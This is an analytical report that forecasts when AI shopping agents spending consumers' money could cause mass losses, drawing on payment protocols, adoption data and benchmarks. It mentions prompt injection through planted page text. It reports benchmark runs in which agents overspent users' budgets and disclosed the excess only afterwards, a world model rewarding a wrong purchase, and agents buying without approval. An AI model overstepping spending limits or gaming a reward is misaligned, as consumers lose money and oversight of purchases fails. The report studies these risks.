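# Forecasting the first large-scale consumer harm from AI agents that spend money

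## What delegated spending is and what would count as systemic harm

Delegated spending is shopping in which an AI agent selects a product and pays for it with a consumer's money, with or without the consumer's final approval. The software, called a shopping agent, runs on a large language model and can search shops, fill a cart and check out. Several such agents reached American consumers in the autumn of 2026. In September Meta (2026) introduced Muse, a personal assistant that can book travel, fill in forms and buy things. In November OpenAI announced a way for ChatGPT's agents to pay by card, available first to US subscribers on its Pro plan (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

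Software that shops for people can make the same mistake, such as ordering the wrong shoes, for everyone who uses it on the same afternoon. This report calls a single cause of many agents' mistakes a shared fault. Examples are a faulty model update or a planted instruction. The resulting errors are correlated, meaning they occur together more often than they would if each agent failed independently. The problem is to forecast when a shared fault will first cost a large number of consumers money, and whether agents' purchases could also disturb a market for people who have never used an agent.

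Published figures on AI shopping mix several things together. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a fraud-prevention company's running count of Black Friday orders, treats an order as agentic only if the agent itself placed it, which makes it an agent-completed order. AI-influenced sales include any purchase in which the shopper used AI at some stage, such as asking a chatbot about shoes before paying in a shop, so their total is much larger. Only agent-completed orders matter here, because in the other cases a person did the buying.

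### One purchase, from request to return

In an example from Link, a consumer wallet run by the payments company Stripe, a user tells an agent to buy a large blue shirt from the online shop SSENSE. Link handles payments for Muse, and Stripe has also connected it to the agents Grok Bot and Instinct.

The instruction specifies the colour, size and shop, but the agent has to decide on the price, fabric, cut and delivery date. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the difficulty of giving full instructions to that of writing a complete contract. Nobody can specify their preferences for every product they might encounter, so an agent's choices will sometimes differ from what its user wanted even when nothing has malfunctioned.

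The agent has the most freedom during search and selection. It decides which pages to open and what to compare, and the user sees little beyond the agent's own account of the results unless they read a log, such as the audit trail that Muse keeps. Anyone who can put text on a page can plant a sentence that the agent mistakes for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Some companies block agents from making purchases. Amazon does so on its platform, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*.

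The agent then fills the cart in one of two ways. If the shop supports a commerce protocol, the agent can use its checkout directly. Otherwise, the agent uses the shop's web pages as a person would, adding items and typing into forms. Forter found that 80% of agent-completed orders on its network were placed the second way in the week of November 23, 2026. An agent using web pages can pick the wrong size from a menu or submit a form twice, as a person can, but the user is not watching.

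At checkout, the agent asks the user to approve the payment. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, a guide for developers, requires the agent to supply an amount and a description of at least 100 characters, plus the shop's name and web address if it will pay with a card number. An itemised list is optional. The user decides based on what the agent wrote. If the agent has misread a product page, it will probably describe the item it thinks it is buying, so the description will look right to the user.

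The next step is confirmation, when the user must approve the purchase before the agent pays. Link gives the user 30 minutes to approve with a face scan, a fingerprint or a passkey. The approval covers only the amount. Link's terms make users responsible for whatever the agent buys, even if it differs from the product the agent first showed them. Constantin describes a ChatGPT Wallet screen on which users review the items and the card as well as the total before they approve.

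Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a published standard for such payments, goes further and ties the user's approval to a specific cart. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop signs the finished checkout, and a screen that runs on ordinary code rather than a language model shows it to the user. The user's approval includes a hash, a short fingerprint of that exact checkout, and the shop must return an error if the fingerprints do not match. If a fault swapped the shirt after approval for another item from the same shop at the same price, the purchase would pass Link's check on the amount but fail AP2's check on the cart. A wrong shirt that was already in the cart at approval would pass both checks unless the user noticed it.

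After approval, the agent receives a payment credential instead of the user's real card. Link typically issues a single-use card number, and ChatGPT Wallet uses a substitute number from the card network. The agent cannot raise the approved amount itself because Stripe requires new approval for any increase. Link can also cap spending per purchase, per day and per thirty days. These limits restrict how much a broken agent can take from each person, but not how many people it can take from.

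Link warns that an approved request does not guarantee that the shop received a payment or created an order, and asks users to check before they approve another request for the same thing. Approving another request without checking can result in a double order. To prevent duplicate requests, Stripe recommends, but does not require, an idempotency key, which is a label that the agent attaches to one intended purchase. A repeated request with the same key returns the first response instead of creating a second request.

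If the wrong shirt arrives, the user has to work out whom to contact. Link handles complaints about charges itself, but refers complaints about delivery to the shop and complaints about the agent's choice to the agent's provider. The user can return the shirt to the shop and check an action log to see what the agent did. Splitting complaints this way makes a shared fault harder to detect, because thousands of people with the same problem may report it to three different places, none of which receives all the reports.

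### Approval, budget or standing order

In late 2026, consumers normally approved each purchase an agent made. Muse, ChatGPT Wallet and Link all required this. With approval required, a wrong order costs the user money only if the user also misses the mistake when approving it.

With a budget, the user approves a sum in advance and the agent spends within it. The industry clearly wants to move this way. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) described spending caps and merchant restrictions that would eventually let agents buy without a manual checkout every time. In October Walmart announced profiles for customers' agents, due in November, that would let customers either approve every transaction or authorise purchases up to a set limit (Сизов, *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent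 Gateway*, 2026). Link's developer page, *Give your agent a wallet you control*, advertises the option to approve a budget and leave the rest to the agent, but according to its support pages, every purchase still requires a biometric check.

With a standing order, the user writes a rule and the agent buys when the rule's conditions are met, perhaps days later. Worldline, a payments company, gives the example of an agent told to buy limited-edition trainers as soon as they go on sale, if the price is under €250. AP2 supports this by having the user sign a set of constraints, against which the shop later checks the agent's cart. The check would catch a price of €260, but not the wrong size if the user never specified one. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that if the shop cannot tell whether a cart meets the constraints, it can send back an error that returns the decision to the user.

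A purchase with an automatic trigger can still require the shopper's approval. Google lets shoppers set a target price for an item and notifies them when the price falls to it, but they must still review the purchase and tap a button. The risk of mass losses depends on whether a person checks each order before the money moves. If nobody does, the budget is the main limit on the damage. If 100,000 people each gave an agent $500 to spend and one fault emptied all of those budgets, the loss would be $50 million. Standing orders also carry the risk that many will execute at the same moment.

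### Making the question settleable

"The first systemic consumer harm" is too vague to forecast, because two people could look at the same event and disagree about whether it qualified. Forecasters need a definition with numbers in it to write resolution criteria and estimate a base rate. Resolution criteria are rules, written in advance, for deciding what evidence will settle a forecasting question and which way. A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past, which forecasters use as a starting point before adjusting for what is new.

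The harm could take three forms, and any one of them would be enough to resolve the forecast question. The thresholds below were chosen for this report and are not a legal or industry standard, and other values would be defensible. The last row gives a lower tier that serves as an early warning and does not resolve the question.

| Form | Threshold | Time window | Cause to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
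| Mass-loss event | At least 100,000 consumers, or $50 million in losses before refunds | 30 days | One shared fault in delegated spending |
| Slow accumulation | The same size, built up in small charges | More than 30 days and up to 24 months, with public recognition at least 90 days after the first wrong charge | One shared fault in delegated spending |
| Market-wide incident | A product's price at least 20% above its average for the previous 30 days, or the product out of stock, at sellers with half or more of national sales | At least 24 hours, starting within 7 days of the agents' purchases | Agents' purchases made up most of the extra demand |
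| Early warning | At least 10,000 consumers, or $5 million in losses before refunds | 30 days | One shared fault in delegated spending |

A public admission by a company involved, a regulator's finding or a court ruling would confirm a case if it supports both the size and the cause of the harm. A settlement counts if it states how many people lost money and how much. Allegations in a lawsuit, press estimates and tallies of angry posts do not count. For a market-wide incident, the admission or finding should be based on sales records that separate agents' orders from everyone else's. An event is dated to the day it crossed the threshold, and the evidence may arrive up to two years later.

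A loss here means the price of something the consumer did not want, or the amount charged above the price they agreed to. It does not include wasted time or a missed bargain. Losses are counted before refunds because refunds, which depend on card rules and consumer law, change who bears a loss but not the size of the event. An approved purchase can still be a loss, because the user may have approved a screen that the agent filled in wrongly. Spending by a thief who uses AI with stolen cards does not count, because the cardholders did not delegate the spending.

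For most kinds of purchase, the harm will reach 100,000 victims before it reaches $50 million. Forter put the average agent-completed order at $218 during the 2026 Black Friday season, so 100,000 unwanted orders would total about $22 million. Harm would reach both thresholds together at $500 a person, close to the $509 that agents spent on an average travel order that autumn. A fault in flight or hotel booking is therefore the most likely way to reach $50 million with fewer than 100,000 victims.

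The shared-fault condition matters even more for slow accumulation than for a mass-loss event. If agents placed ten million orders over two years and 1% went wrong for unrelated reasons, there would be 100,000 wrong orders but no systemic harm. A $6 monthly subscription that agents kept renewing against users' wishes would meet the condition, because the charges would share a fault. If such charges reached the threshold within any 30-day period, the case would be a mass-loss event.

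The market-wide form rests on Hadfield and Koh's argument that agents' mistakes do not distort prices if each buyer is too small to move the price and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If either condition fails, for instance because many agents favour the same marketplace or a third party manipulates their choices, prices can stop reflecting what people want. The argument is theoretical and gives no estimate of how large the distortion would be. Unlike the other two forms, this one does not require a malfunction. A hundred thousand standing orders could each work as intended and together exhaust the stock of a product. Limited-edition trainers already sell out without agents, so the test is whether agents supplied most of the extra demand.

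### Three invented cases

If a woman asks her agent for a large blue shirt and it buys a $900 jacket, she has lost money through delegated spending and may struggle to get it back. But one person's loss is far below even the early-warning tier. The case would matter to a forecaster only if an investigation found that the same fault had caused many other wrong orders.

In the second case, a provider's servers fail on Black Friday, and for six hours two million people cannot buy anything through their agents. Many miss discounts they had counted on. The outage does not count as systemic harm because no money left their accounts for anything unwanted. Temporary card holds would not change that, since Link gives shops up to seven days to collect an authorised payment, after which the hold lapses without a charge. The outage could count if a backlog of standing orders fired at once when service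 returned and drove up prices for other shoppers.

The third case is a faulty update that makes an agent place every order twice, affecting 200,000 users in one week. At $218 an order, the unwanted purchases come to $43.6 million. That is below the dollar threshold, but the number of people affected is twice what a mass-loss event requires, and the event counts even if every shop refunds every customer the next day. If each second order needed its own approval and more than half of the users refused it, fewer than 100,000 would lose money and the event would drop to the early-warning tier. If users had instead approved a budget, they would not be asked about the second order. AP2 forbids an agent to present another pre-signed authorisation until it has received a rejection of the previous one, but it relies on the shopping agent to follow this rule, and in this case the shopping agent is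 faulty.

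## How much agents spend now and how fast it is growing

The faulty update in the last example affected 200,000 people who had all bought through the same agent in one week. Probably no agent had that many buyers in late 2026. According to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026), AI agents placed about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday. Stripe recorded only $20 million in agent orders over the whole weekend. But some widely quoted figures put AI's share of online shopping about a thousand times higher, and agents' orders have multiplied within a year. Forecasters need to know what each figure measures before asking how long the growth can last.

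### What the competing figures count

The largest figures are for AI-influenced sales. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, forecast that AI agents would influence $73 billion of sales in Cyber Week 2025, the days around Black Friday and Cyber Monday. It later put that week's spending at $336.6 billion worldwide, so if the forecast was right, AI influenced 22% of it. For Black Friday alone, Salesforce's estimate was $14.2 billion out of $79 billion, or 18% (Nawrocki, 2025). The United States accounted for $3 billion of the $14.2 billion, according to Reuters' *AI helps drive record $11.8 billion in Black Friday online spending* (2025).

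Salesforce does not present these sales as purchases by agents, and in July 2026 it wrote that fully autonomous purchasing "remains early". The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI. This is a share of shoppers, though it is easy to misread as a share of sales.

Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) uses a narrower measure, AI traffic, which counts visits by people who reached a shop's site by clicking a link in an AI service. Adobe, which also sells software to retailers, draws on more than a trillion visits to US retail sites. On Cyber Monday 2026, AI traffic was 91% higher than a year before, and these visits led to a purchase 72% more often than other visits. But AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to a Bain analysis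 cited in Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026).

Agents also visit shops themselves, mostly to browse. In August 2025, 86.6% of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security observed went to product and search pages, and agents rarely reached the checkout. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that traffic from shopping agents at commercetools, a company that sells shop software, quadrupled in a month around Black Friday 2026. Since agents mostly browse, orders may not have quadrupled too.

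Sales through AI platforms such as ChatGPT are a broader category than orders completed by agents, but a narrower one than all sales influenced by AI. EMARKETER's *Retailers hold AI commerce advantage over ChatGPT* forecasts $19.74 billion of these sales in 2026. In December 2025, EMARKETER had projected about 4% more. It also cut its outlook for 2027 and beyond, partly because shoppers showed little interest in letting AI make the purchase for them. Spread evenly over the year, $19.74 billion is $54 million a day. Agent orders through Stripe averaged $5 million a day over four of the busiest shopping days of the year. Stripe's figure doesn't cover every agent's orders, but the gap is so wide that people probably complete most of the sales in EMARKETER's forecast themselves.

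AI can influence 18% of online orders even if agents place only one in 6,150. By a rough calculation, out of 6,150 orders, AI influences about 1,100, visitors who follow links from AI services place about 105, and an agent places one. The figure of 105 assumes that these links bring in 1% of visits and that those visitors buy 72% more often than others. The inputs come from different years and countries, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

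### Black Friday weekend 2026

Stripe is the only company to have reported the dollar value of agents' orders. It recorded $20 million of them between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to a December 1 *New York Times* report summarised in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in payments over the same period a year earlier, so agents' share was about 0.05% by value, or less if Stripe's total grew. At Forter's average of $218 an order, $20 million is about 92,000 orders. Even if all of them had gone wrong, they would not have amounted to a mass-loss event.

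The low number is easier to believe because Stripe, whose Link wallet handles payments for Muse, would gain from a higher one. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, told the newspaper that this was "a three-month-old technology" and that its users seem to be coming back. Brian Stempeck of Evertune, a startup that tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth disappointing.

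The payments company Adyen (2026) processed $49 billion over the weekend. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that agents' transactions made up less than 0.5% of what Adyen processed. If that share refers to value, agents spent less than $245 million through Adyen. If it refers to orders, the 0.5% limit is about thirty times the share of one in 6,150, so Adyen's figure is compatible with the others but does little to narrow the estimate.

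Accertify, which screens merchants' orders for fraud, found that agents placed orders at 55% of the online retailers in its 2026 Black Friday sample but made well under 1% of purchases. A retailer counts toward the 55% if it received even one agent order. Accertify's 2025 Black Friday data covered 27 million retail transactions worth $3.73 billion, according to the news agency AAP. If the 2026 sample was about as large and agents placed one order in 6,150, it contained about 4,400 agent orders.

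Manic's figure of one in 6,150 can be checked against Stripe's numbers. If Stripe's total grew by 19% from 2025, as the value of approved orders on Forter's network did, agents accounted for about one dollar in 2,400. On Forter's network, agents' orders average $218 and direct purchases $98, so at those sizes agents placed about one order in 5,300. Stripe also processes payments unrelated to shopping, such as business software subscriptions, and excluding them would raise the agents' share. The true share of shop orders could well be two or three times Manic's figure, but it is unlikely to be thirty times as high.

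From November 26 to 30, agents placed 197 times as many orders on Forter's network as in the peak season of 2025. But Forter gives agents' orders only as multiples and shares, so the number of orders could still be small. The network approved $9.9 billion of orders over those days, or about 100 million orders at $98 each. If agents' share there was also one in 6,150, they placed about 16,000 orders, up from about 80 in a comparable period of 2025. The multiple also changed considerably during the weekend. *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) cited it as 115 on November 30, and Forter's page reached 197 with that day's update.

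Order sizes also vary widely around the $218 average. Over the 90 days to November 29, 72% of agents' orders on Forter's network were under $200, while the 4% over $1,000 pulled up the average.

These companies' figures can't be added together because one purchase can pass through several of them, for instance when Muse pays with a Link card at a shop that uses Adyen for payments and Forter for fraud checks. All of these companies also sell to merchants, who spend more on software, fraud screening and payment services if they believe that agents are about to become important customers. Forter's page, for example, advises shops not to block agents and offers them a free check of their readiness. Low figures from Stripe and Adyen run against that commercial interest, so they are better evidence of how much agents spend than Forter's multiple. Forter's series is still the best available evidence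 of how fast that spending is growing.

### Muse's launch and Amazon's block

*Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Meta introduced Muse on September 8 and that Forter began detecting its orders on September 21. That week, agent orders on Forter's network were 229% higher than a month earlier. By the end of November, agent orders had reached 16 times their level in the first week of September, and Muse was placing about half of them.

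Most of this growth came from agents that buy through shops' own web pages, as Muse does. In the week of September 7, only 15% of agents' orders went through those pages, and the rest used a commerce protocol. By the week of November 23, the web pages' share was 80%. If total orders in the week of September 7 were about the same as in the first week of the month, orders through web pages grew roughly 85-fold in eleven weeks and protocol orders about fourfold, so web pages accounted for about five-sixths of the increase. Agents can start buying through a shop's web pages without any agreement with the shop, which helps explain how orders could rise so quickly after a single product launch.

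Muse has far more users than buyers. Its downloads doubled between September and November, when they passed 20 million, and Faisal reports that it was the top free app in the United States. If Muse placed half of the agent orders that Stripe recorded over the Black Friday weekend, that was about one order for every 400 downloads. Agents' orders could therefore grow several times over even if Muse gained no new users. Meta has a motive to increase orders per user, because Muse is free and, as Landymore notes, the company is counting on transaction fees to cover its cost. Meta has also put Muse into Instagram's direct messages in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan and Singapore, according to *Meta 旗下 AI 助理 Muse 橫掃電商訂單 囊括逾半自動下單市占* (林, 2026).

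Shops can block such an agent, and Amazon, the most important one, has done so. *Amazon asks Meta to remove it from the Muse AI agent experience* (James, 2026) reports that Amazon made the request in September, complaining that it had received no advance notice. By late November the two companies were negotiating an end to the block. According to 林, they mainly disagreed over how to share advertising revenue and who controls the search results. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said that third-party agents had not yet proved more convenient than going straight to a retailer's site, but he did not rule out working with them. Amazon also has its own assistant, which the consulting firm Kearney estimates supported $12 billion of additional sales in 2025.

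Amazon takes 59% of AI-assisted purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Wins 59% of AI-Assisted Purchases as Checkout Becomes the Prize* (2026). If people wanted to spread their agents' orders across shops in the same way, Amazon's block on agents would be stopping 59 of every 100 orders, and lifting it would multiply the total number of agent orders by about 2.4. The real gain would be smaller, because some people whose agent cannot buy from Amazon already let it buy the same thing elsewhere. An agreement to lift the block could still make Amazon's agent orders jump within weeks.

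### What shoppers say they would allow

Surveys suggest much more demand than the order counts do, and their results depend heavily on the question asked. In January 2026 Accenture surveyed 25,590 consumers in 16 countries. 74% said they would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, though this doesn't mean they would use one. Only 9% said they were open to fully autonomous shopping.

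Radial, a logistics company that serves retailers, commissioned two surveys of 1,000 US consumers each in December 2025 and January 2026. Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* reports that 58% were open to placing orders through an AI assistant and 6% had done so. Small changes in wording affected the answers, with 53% saying they would require approval before any purchase goes through and 34% saying they would let an assistant take actions only if they approve each one. Another 21% did not want AI acting on their behalf.

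*Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that when Muse launched, most consumers still said they did not trust AI enough to spend their money. Morning Consult, polling for Visa in October, found that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. *Retailers go all in on AI, shoppers hit the brakes at checkout* (Gupta, 2026) reports a similar finding from Adyen in Australia, where 64% of people use AI to shop but most do not trust it to complete a purchase. However, 64% of consumers expect to use AI shopping agents within two years, according to the *2026 global digital shopping index* (PYMNTS Intelligence, 2026).

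The survey results are consistent with Manic's figure of one order in 6,150, because surveys count people rather than purchases. If 6% of consumers each let an agent place one in every hundred of their orders, agents would place 0.06% of all orders, less than four times Manic's figure. Most people who have tried an agent probably use it rarely or tried it only once.

By the same arithmetic, if the 9% who are open to fully autonomous shopping handed over every online purchase, agents would place about 9% of orders, assuming these people shop as much as everyone else. Anything beyond that would have to come from people who want to approve each purchase. The 58% in Radial's surveys could supply 10% of orders by giving an agent about one purchase in six. The volume of agent purchases could therefore grow without an increase in unsupervised spending, so a forecast of mass losses has to track the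 two separately.

### Six doublings to 1%, nine to 10%

A share of one order in 6,150 would have to grow 61.5 times to reach 1%, which is 5.9 doublings, and 615 times to reach 10%, which is 9.3 doublings.

Ndidi Oteh, the chief executive of Accenture Song, the consulting firm's marketing arm, expects something close to the higher figure within a year. At a conference on December 7, Oteh estimated that agents had made fewer than 1% of US purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, and predicted about 10% in 2027, "around Cyber Monday, I think easily". Ami Badani, the chief marketing officer of the chip designer Arm, agreed. If agents' share is now just under 1%, it would have to grow slightly more than tenfold to reach 10%, but if it is one in 6,150, which is also under 1%, it would have to double every 39 days for a year.

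Forter's data show sixteenfold growth between early September and late November, which is four doublings, or one every 22 days. Growth over the full year was 197 times, which is 7.6 doublings, or one every 48 days. The live figure is unstable, but using 115 instead of 197 would lengthen the doubling time only to 53 days. Dividing 197 by 16 gives about twelvefold growth between Cyber Week 2025 and the start of September 2026, before Muse existed, or one doubling every 77 days.

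Adobe's AI traffic grew more slowly. It rose 1,373% in the two years to Cyber Monday 2026 and 91% in the second of those years, so it must have grown nearly eightfold in the first. The table starts from one order in 6,150 at the end of November 2026 and assumes each growth rate stays constant.

| Pace | Doubling time | Reaches 1% | Reaches 10% | Share on Cyber Monday 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orders, September to November 2026 (Forter) | 22 days | April 2027 | June 2027 | Over 100%, so impossible |
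| Pace needed for Oteh's forecast | 39 days | July 2027 | November 2027 | 10% |
| Agent orders, Cyber Week 2025 to Cyber Week 2026 (Forter) | 48 days | September 2027 | February 2028 | 3.2% |
| Agent orders before Muse, late 2025 to early September 2026 (Forter) | 77 days | March 2028 | November 2028 | 0.4% |
| AI traffic, Cyber Monday 2024 to 2025 (Adobe) | 124 days | December 2028 | January 2030 | 0.1% |
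| AI traffic, Cyber Monday 2025 to 2026 (Adobe) | 13 months | 2033 | 2036 | 0.03% |

If the autumn pace continued, agents would be placing every online order by early September 2027. But that pace reflects the launch of a heavily promoted free app and the start of Christmas shopping, neither of which will happen every three months. The 77-day figure, by contrast, understates growth because it compares a holiday peak with an ordinary week in September. All the Forter rows also slightly overstate the growth in agents' share of orders, because they use the growth in agents' orders without adjusting for the growth in everyone else's.

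Growth of this kind can slow quickly. AI traffic was up 805% from a year earlier on Black Friday 2025, 393% in the first quarter of 2026 and 91% on Cyber Monday 2026. Agents' orders are at an earlier stage and may have more fast growth ahead, but they can also fall. OpenAI opened a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025 and closed it within six months, citing a lack of flexibility, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. By the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT was placing orders again.

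Oteh could still be right about 10%, but only if the starting share is higher than it looks, Amazon opens its shop early in the year, and growth barely slows from a year that included Muse's launch. If the true starting share is three times Manic's figure, 1.6 fewer doublings are needed, and an agreement with Amazon could remove up to 1.3 more. That would leave 6.4 doublings, or one every 57 days, which is slower than agents' orders grew over the past year. A probability of about 5% seems fair.

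Agents' share of orders on Cyber Monday 2027 is much more likely to be between 0.4% and 3%, and 1% is a reasonable central guess. US shoppers spent $48.6 billion online in Cyber Week 2026, according to Adobe. If agents placed one order in 6,150 and their orders were 2.2 times the usual size, they spent about $18 million of that. At 1% of orders, they would spend about $1.1 billion in the same five days. The total would be lower if agents move on to cheap routine purchases such as paper towels, as Oteh expects them to do after travel.

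## How often shopping agents make costly mistakes

If agents spend $1.1 billion in Cyber Week 2027 and 2% of it goes on things nobody wanted, shoppers will lose $22 million before refunds. The 2% is an assumed harmful error rate, the share of agent-completed orders that the consumer did not want and that nobody caught before payment. Public evidence about the real rate is indirect and comes mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare agents. Benchmarks typically record whether an agent finished a task but not whether it wasted money.

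### How a web benchmark works

A web benchmark needs a written task, a site where the agent attempts it, and a check for success. In WebShop, a shopping benchmark from 2022, the agent receives a complete request and searches a simulated shop. It is scored on how well its purchase meets the request. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) points out that WebShop doesn't label the individual steps as right or wrong. WebArena followed with 812 tasks on five sites that researchers host themselves, and a script checks the result. Every agent sees the same pages and can press "buy" without spending money.

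Real shops change their layouts and block bots, so later benchmarks moved to live sites. One of them, Online-Mind2Web, takes its tasks from 136 popular websites, according to Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web*. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), agents completed far fewer tasks on live sites than earlier results had suggested, and the sites rather than the agents caused some of those failures. *Back to Basics* (2026) left nine Online-Mind2Web sites out of its tests because they blocked the researchers' network.

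A script usually can't read a real shop's records, so a person or a second language model judges success, often from screenshots. The choice of judge can change a score substantially. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists an agent called Navigator at 78.7% on Online-Mind2Web with human judges and 64.7% with an automated one. Automated judges probably also mark some failures as successes. *Back to Basics* removed 107 tasks from another live benchmark, WebVoyager, because they were outdated or impossible from the researchers' network. The judge had passed 17 of them.

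Several benchmarks deal only with shopping. ShoppingBench tests whether agents make the most of discounts and free-shipping offers, and DeepShop adds attributes, filters and sorting to product searches, according to *AgenticShop* (2026). WebMall simulates four shops with a total of 4,421 offers. Only 15 of its 91 tasks involve filling a cart or checking out, according to *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), and the rest test searching and comparing. An agent could therefore do well on most of WebMall without reaching checkout, where it could lose someone's money.

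### Scores from 7% to 97%

Results from 2026 span almost the whole range. The two highest in the table come from Steel.dev's list, and the figure for GPT-5.5 comes from *HyWe* (2026). *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) and *WebArena-Pro* (2026) cover two successors to WebArena. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on shopping errands in invented shops, and *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on everyday tasks on live sites.

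| Benchmark | Where the agent works | System | Published | Tasks or runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Live sites | Browser Use Cloud | 2026 | 97% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live sites | GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 93% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live sites | GPT-5.5 | October 2026 | 75% |
| WebArena-Verified | Self-hosted sites | NorthCUA-Pro | November 2026 | 74% |
| WebArena-Verified | Self-hosted sites | GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 72% |
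| WebArena-Pro | Reproducible test sites | GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 (tied) | November 2026 | 62% |
| Shopping and checkout errands (Olieslagers and colleagues) | Invented shops | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 48% |
| Shopping and checkout errands (Olieslagers and colleagues) | Invented shops | GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 41% |
| ClawBench | Live sites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 33% |
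| ClawBench | Live sites | GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 7% |

GPT-5.4 appears near the top for Online-Mind2Web and at the very bottom for ClawBench. Much of the gap comes from differences in the tasks. Zhang and colleagues class Online-Mind2Web as read-only, and its tasks include opening the reviews of a recipe with beef sirloin. ClawBench tasks include placing orders, booking appointments and filling in long forms. The judge and the software that connected the model to the browser also differed. On ClawBench, GPT-5.4 quit in 85 of its 153 runs.

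A human completed each of ClawBench's 153 tasks to provide a reference for the judge. This human baseline is 100% partly because the researchers kept only tasks that suited the test. None of the eight models came close, and 68 of the tasks were not completed by any of them.

In *WebMall* (2025), whose results now include GPT-5.4, the best agents completed fewer than 65% of the tasks that involved finding the cheapest offer or interpreting a vague request. Missing the cheapest offer doesn't count as a loss under the definition used here, but buying an unsuitable product after a vague request would.

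These scores also go out of date quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest agents would therefore probably do better on the shopping errands than the agents in the table.

### Cheap failures and expensive successes

GPT-5.4 failed 93% of ClawBench tasks, but it would have bought the wrong thing less often than that. For each task, a human first identified the network request that would commit the order, and a browser extension blocked that request whenever an agent sent it, so Zhang and colleagues could see how far each agent got without anyone paying. In six of the eight models, many failures happened at the final confirmation step, where the agent reached the last page but did not press the button. Other runs ended at bot checks or because the model refused a harmless request. In these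 cases, a user would have lost some time but no money.

Olieslagers and colleagues come closer to separating the two kinds of failure. They work for Wajo, which makes an assistant called Fo, and they built a simulated world in which a grader can read each shop's records after a run. Twenty-eight of their errands contained a trap. Twenty-four of the traps involved spending, such as a price that rises at checkout, and the other four involved contacting people without permission. Each system attempted each errand three times.

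| System | Finished within the user's limits | Broke a limit | Failed without breaking a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fo | 61% | 6% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% | 13% | 44% |
| OpenClaw, an open-source assistant | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 38% | 25% | 37% |

Claude Opus 5.5 failed to finish properly in nearly half of these runs but broke a limit in only one in twelve. Overspending often happened at checkout. When shipping pushed the total over the user's budget, the plain models tended to pay and report the excess afterwards, while Fo stopped.

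The middle column has errors in both directions as an estimate of how often agents would fill a cart wrongly in real life. Its figures are raised by the fact that every errand contained a trap, which most ordinary purchases don't. They are lowered by leaving out any agent that bought the wrong item within the budget, which would appear in the last column as a failure that broke no limit. Wajo also has an interest in Fo's lead over the other systems, though not in how those systems rank among themselves.

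Claude Opus 5.5 completed 64% of its runs on errands that tested completion, and it completed 57% of errands in all three runs. If each run had an independent 64% chance of success, it would have completed only 26% of errands all three times. The agent mostly fails on the same errands each time, so a confusing checkout page will probably cause the same failure for many of its customers. Few benchmarks report repeated runs, but interest is growing. Princeton HAL has stopped adding models to its leaderboard to concentrate on measuring reliability.

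Some purchases scored as successes would waste a user's money. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) gives an example from a world model, a language model that imitates a website so that agents can practise on it. An agent told to buy a 3.5-ounce product for meat or seafood for under $20 bought a children's protein shake listed at $100, and the world model marked the purchase as a success. Replaying the agent's clicks in the actual test environment exposed the mistake. An agent trained on the world model's verdict would be rewarded for buying the shake.

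Checking the finished order can also miss a purchase that the user never approved. An agent may buy the right shoes at the right price without asking the user before it pays. Olieslagers and colleagues therefore checked the log of each run as well as the shop's records.

### Six kinds of wrong order

The kind of mistake largely determines whether a confirmation step can catch it.

| Error | Example | What the user could notice before paying |
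|---|---|---|
| Wrong item | A protein shake instead of a meat rub | The mistake, if the screen shows the real product and not only the agent's description |
| Wrong quantity | Four cartons of eggs instead of one | The mistake, if the screen lists quantities |
| Wrong price or terms | A delivery fee above the budget, or a ticket without refunds | The total, but often not the terms |
| Duplicate order | The same shoes twice | Little, because each order looks normal on its own |
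| Purchase without approval | An order placed when the user only wanted suggestions | Nothing, because there is no confirmation |
| Unwanted subscription | A trial that renews every month | The first charge, but perhaps not the renewals |

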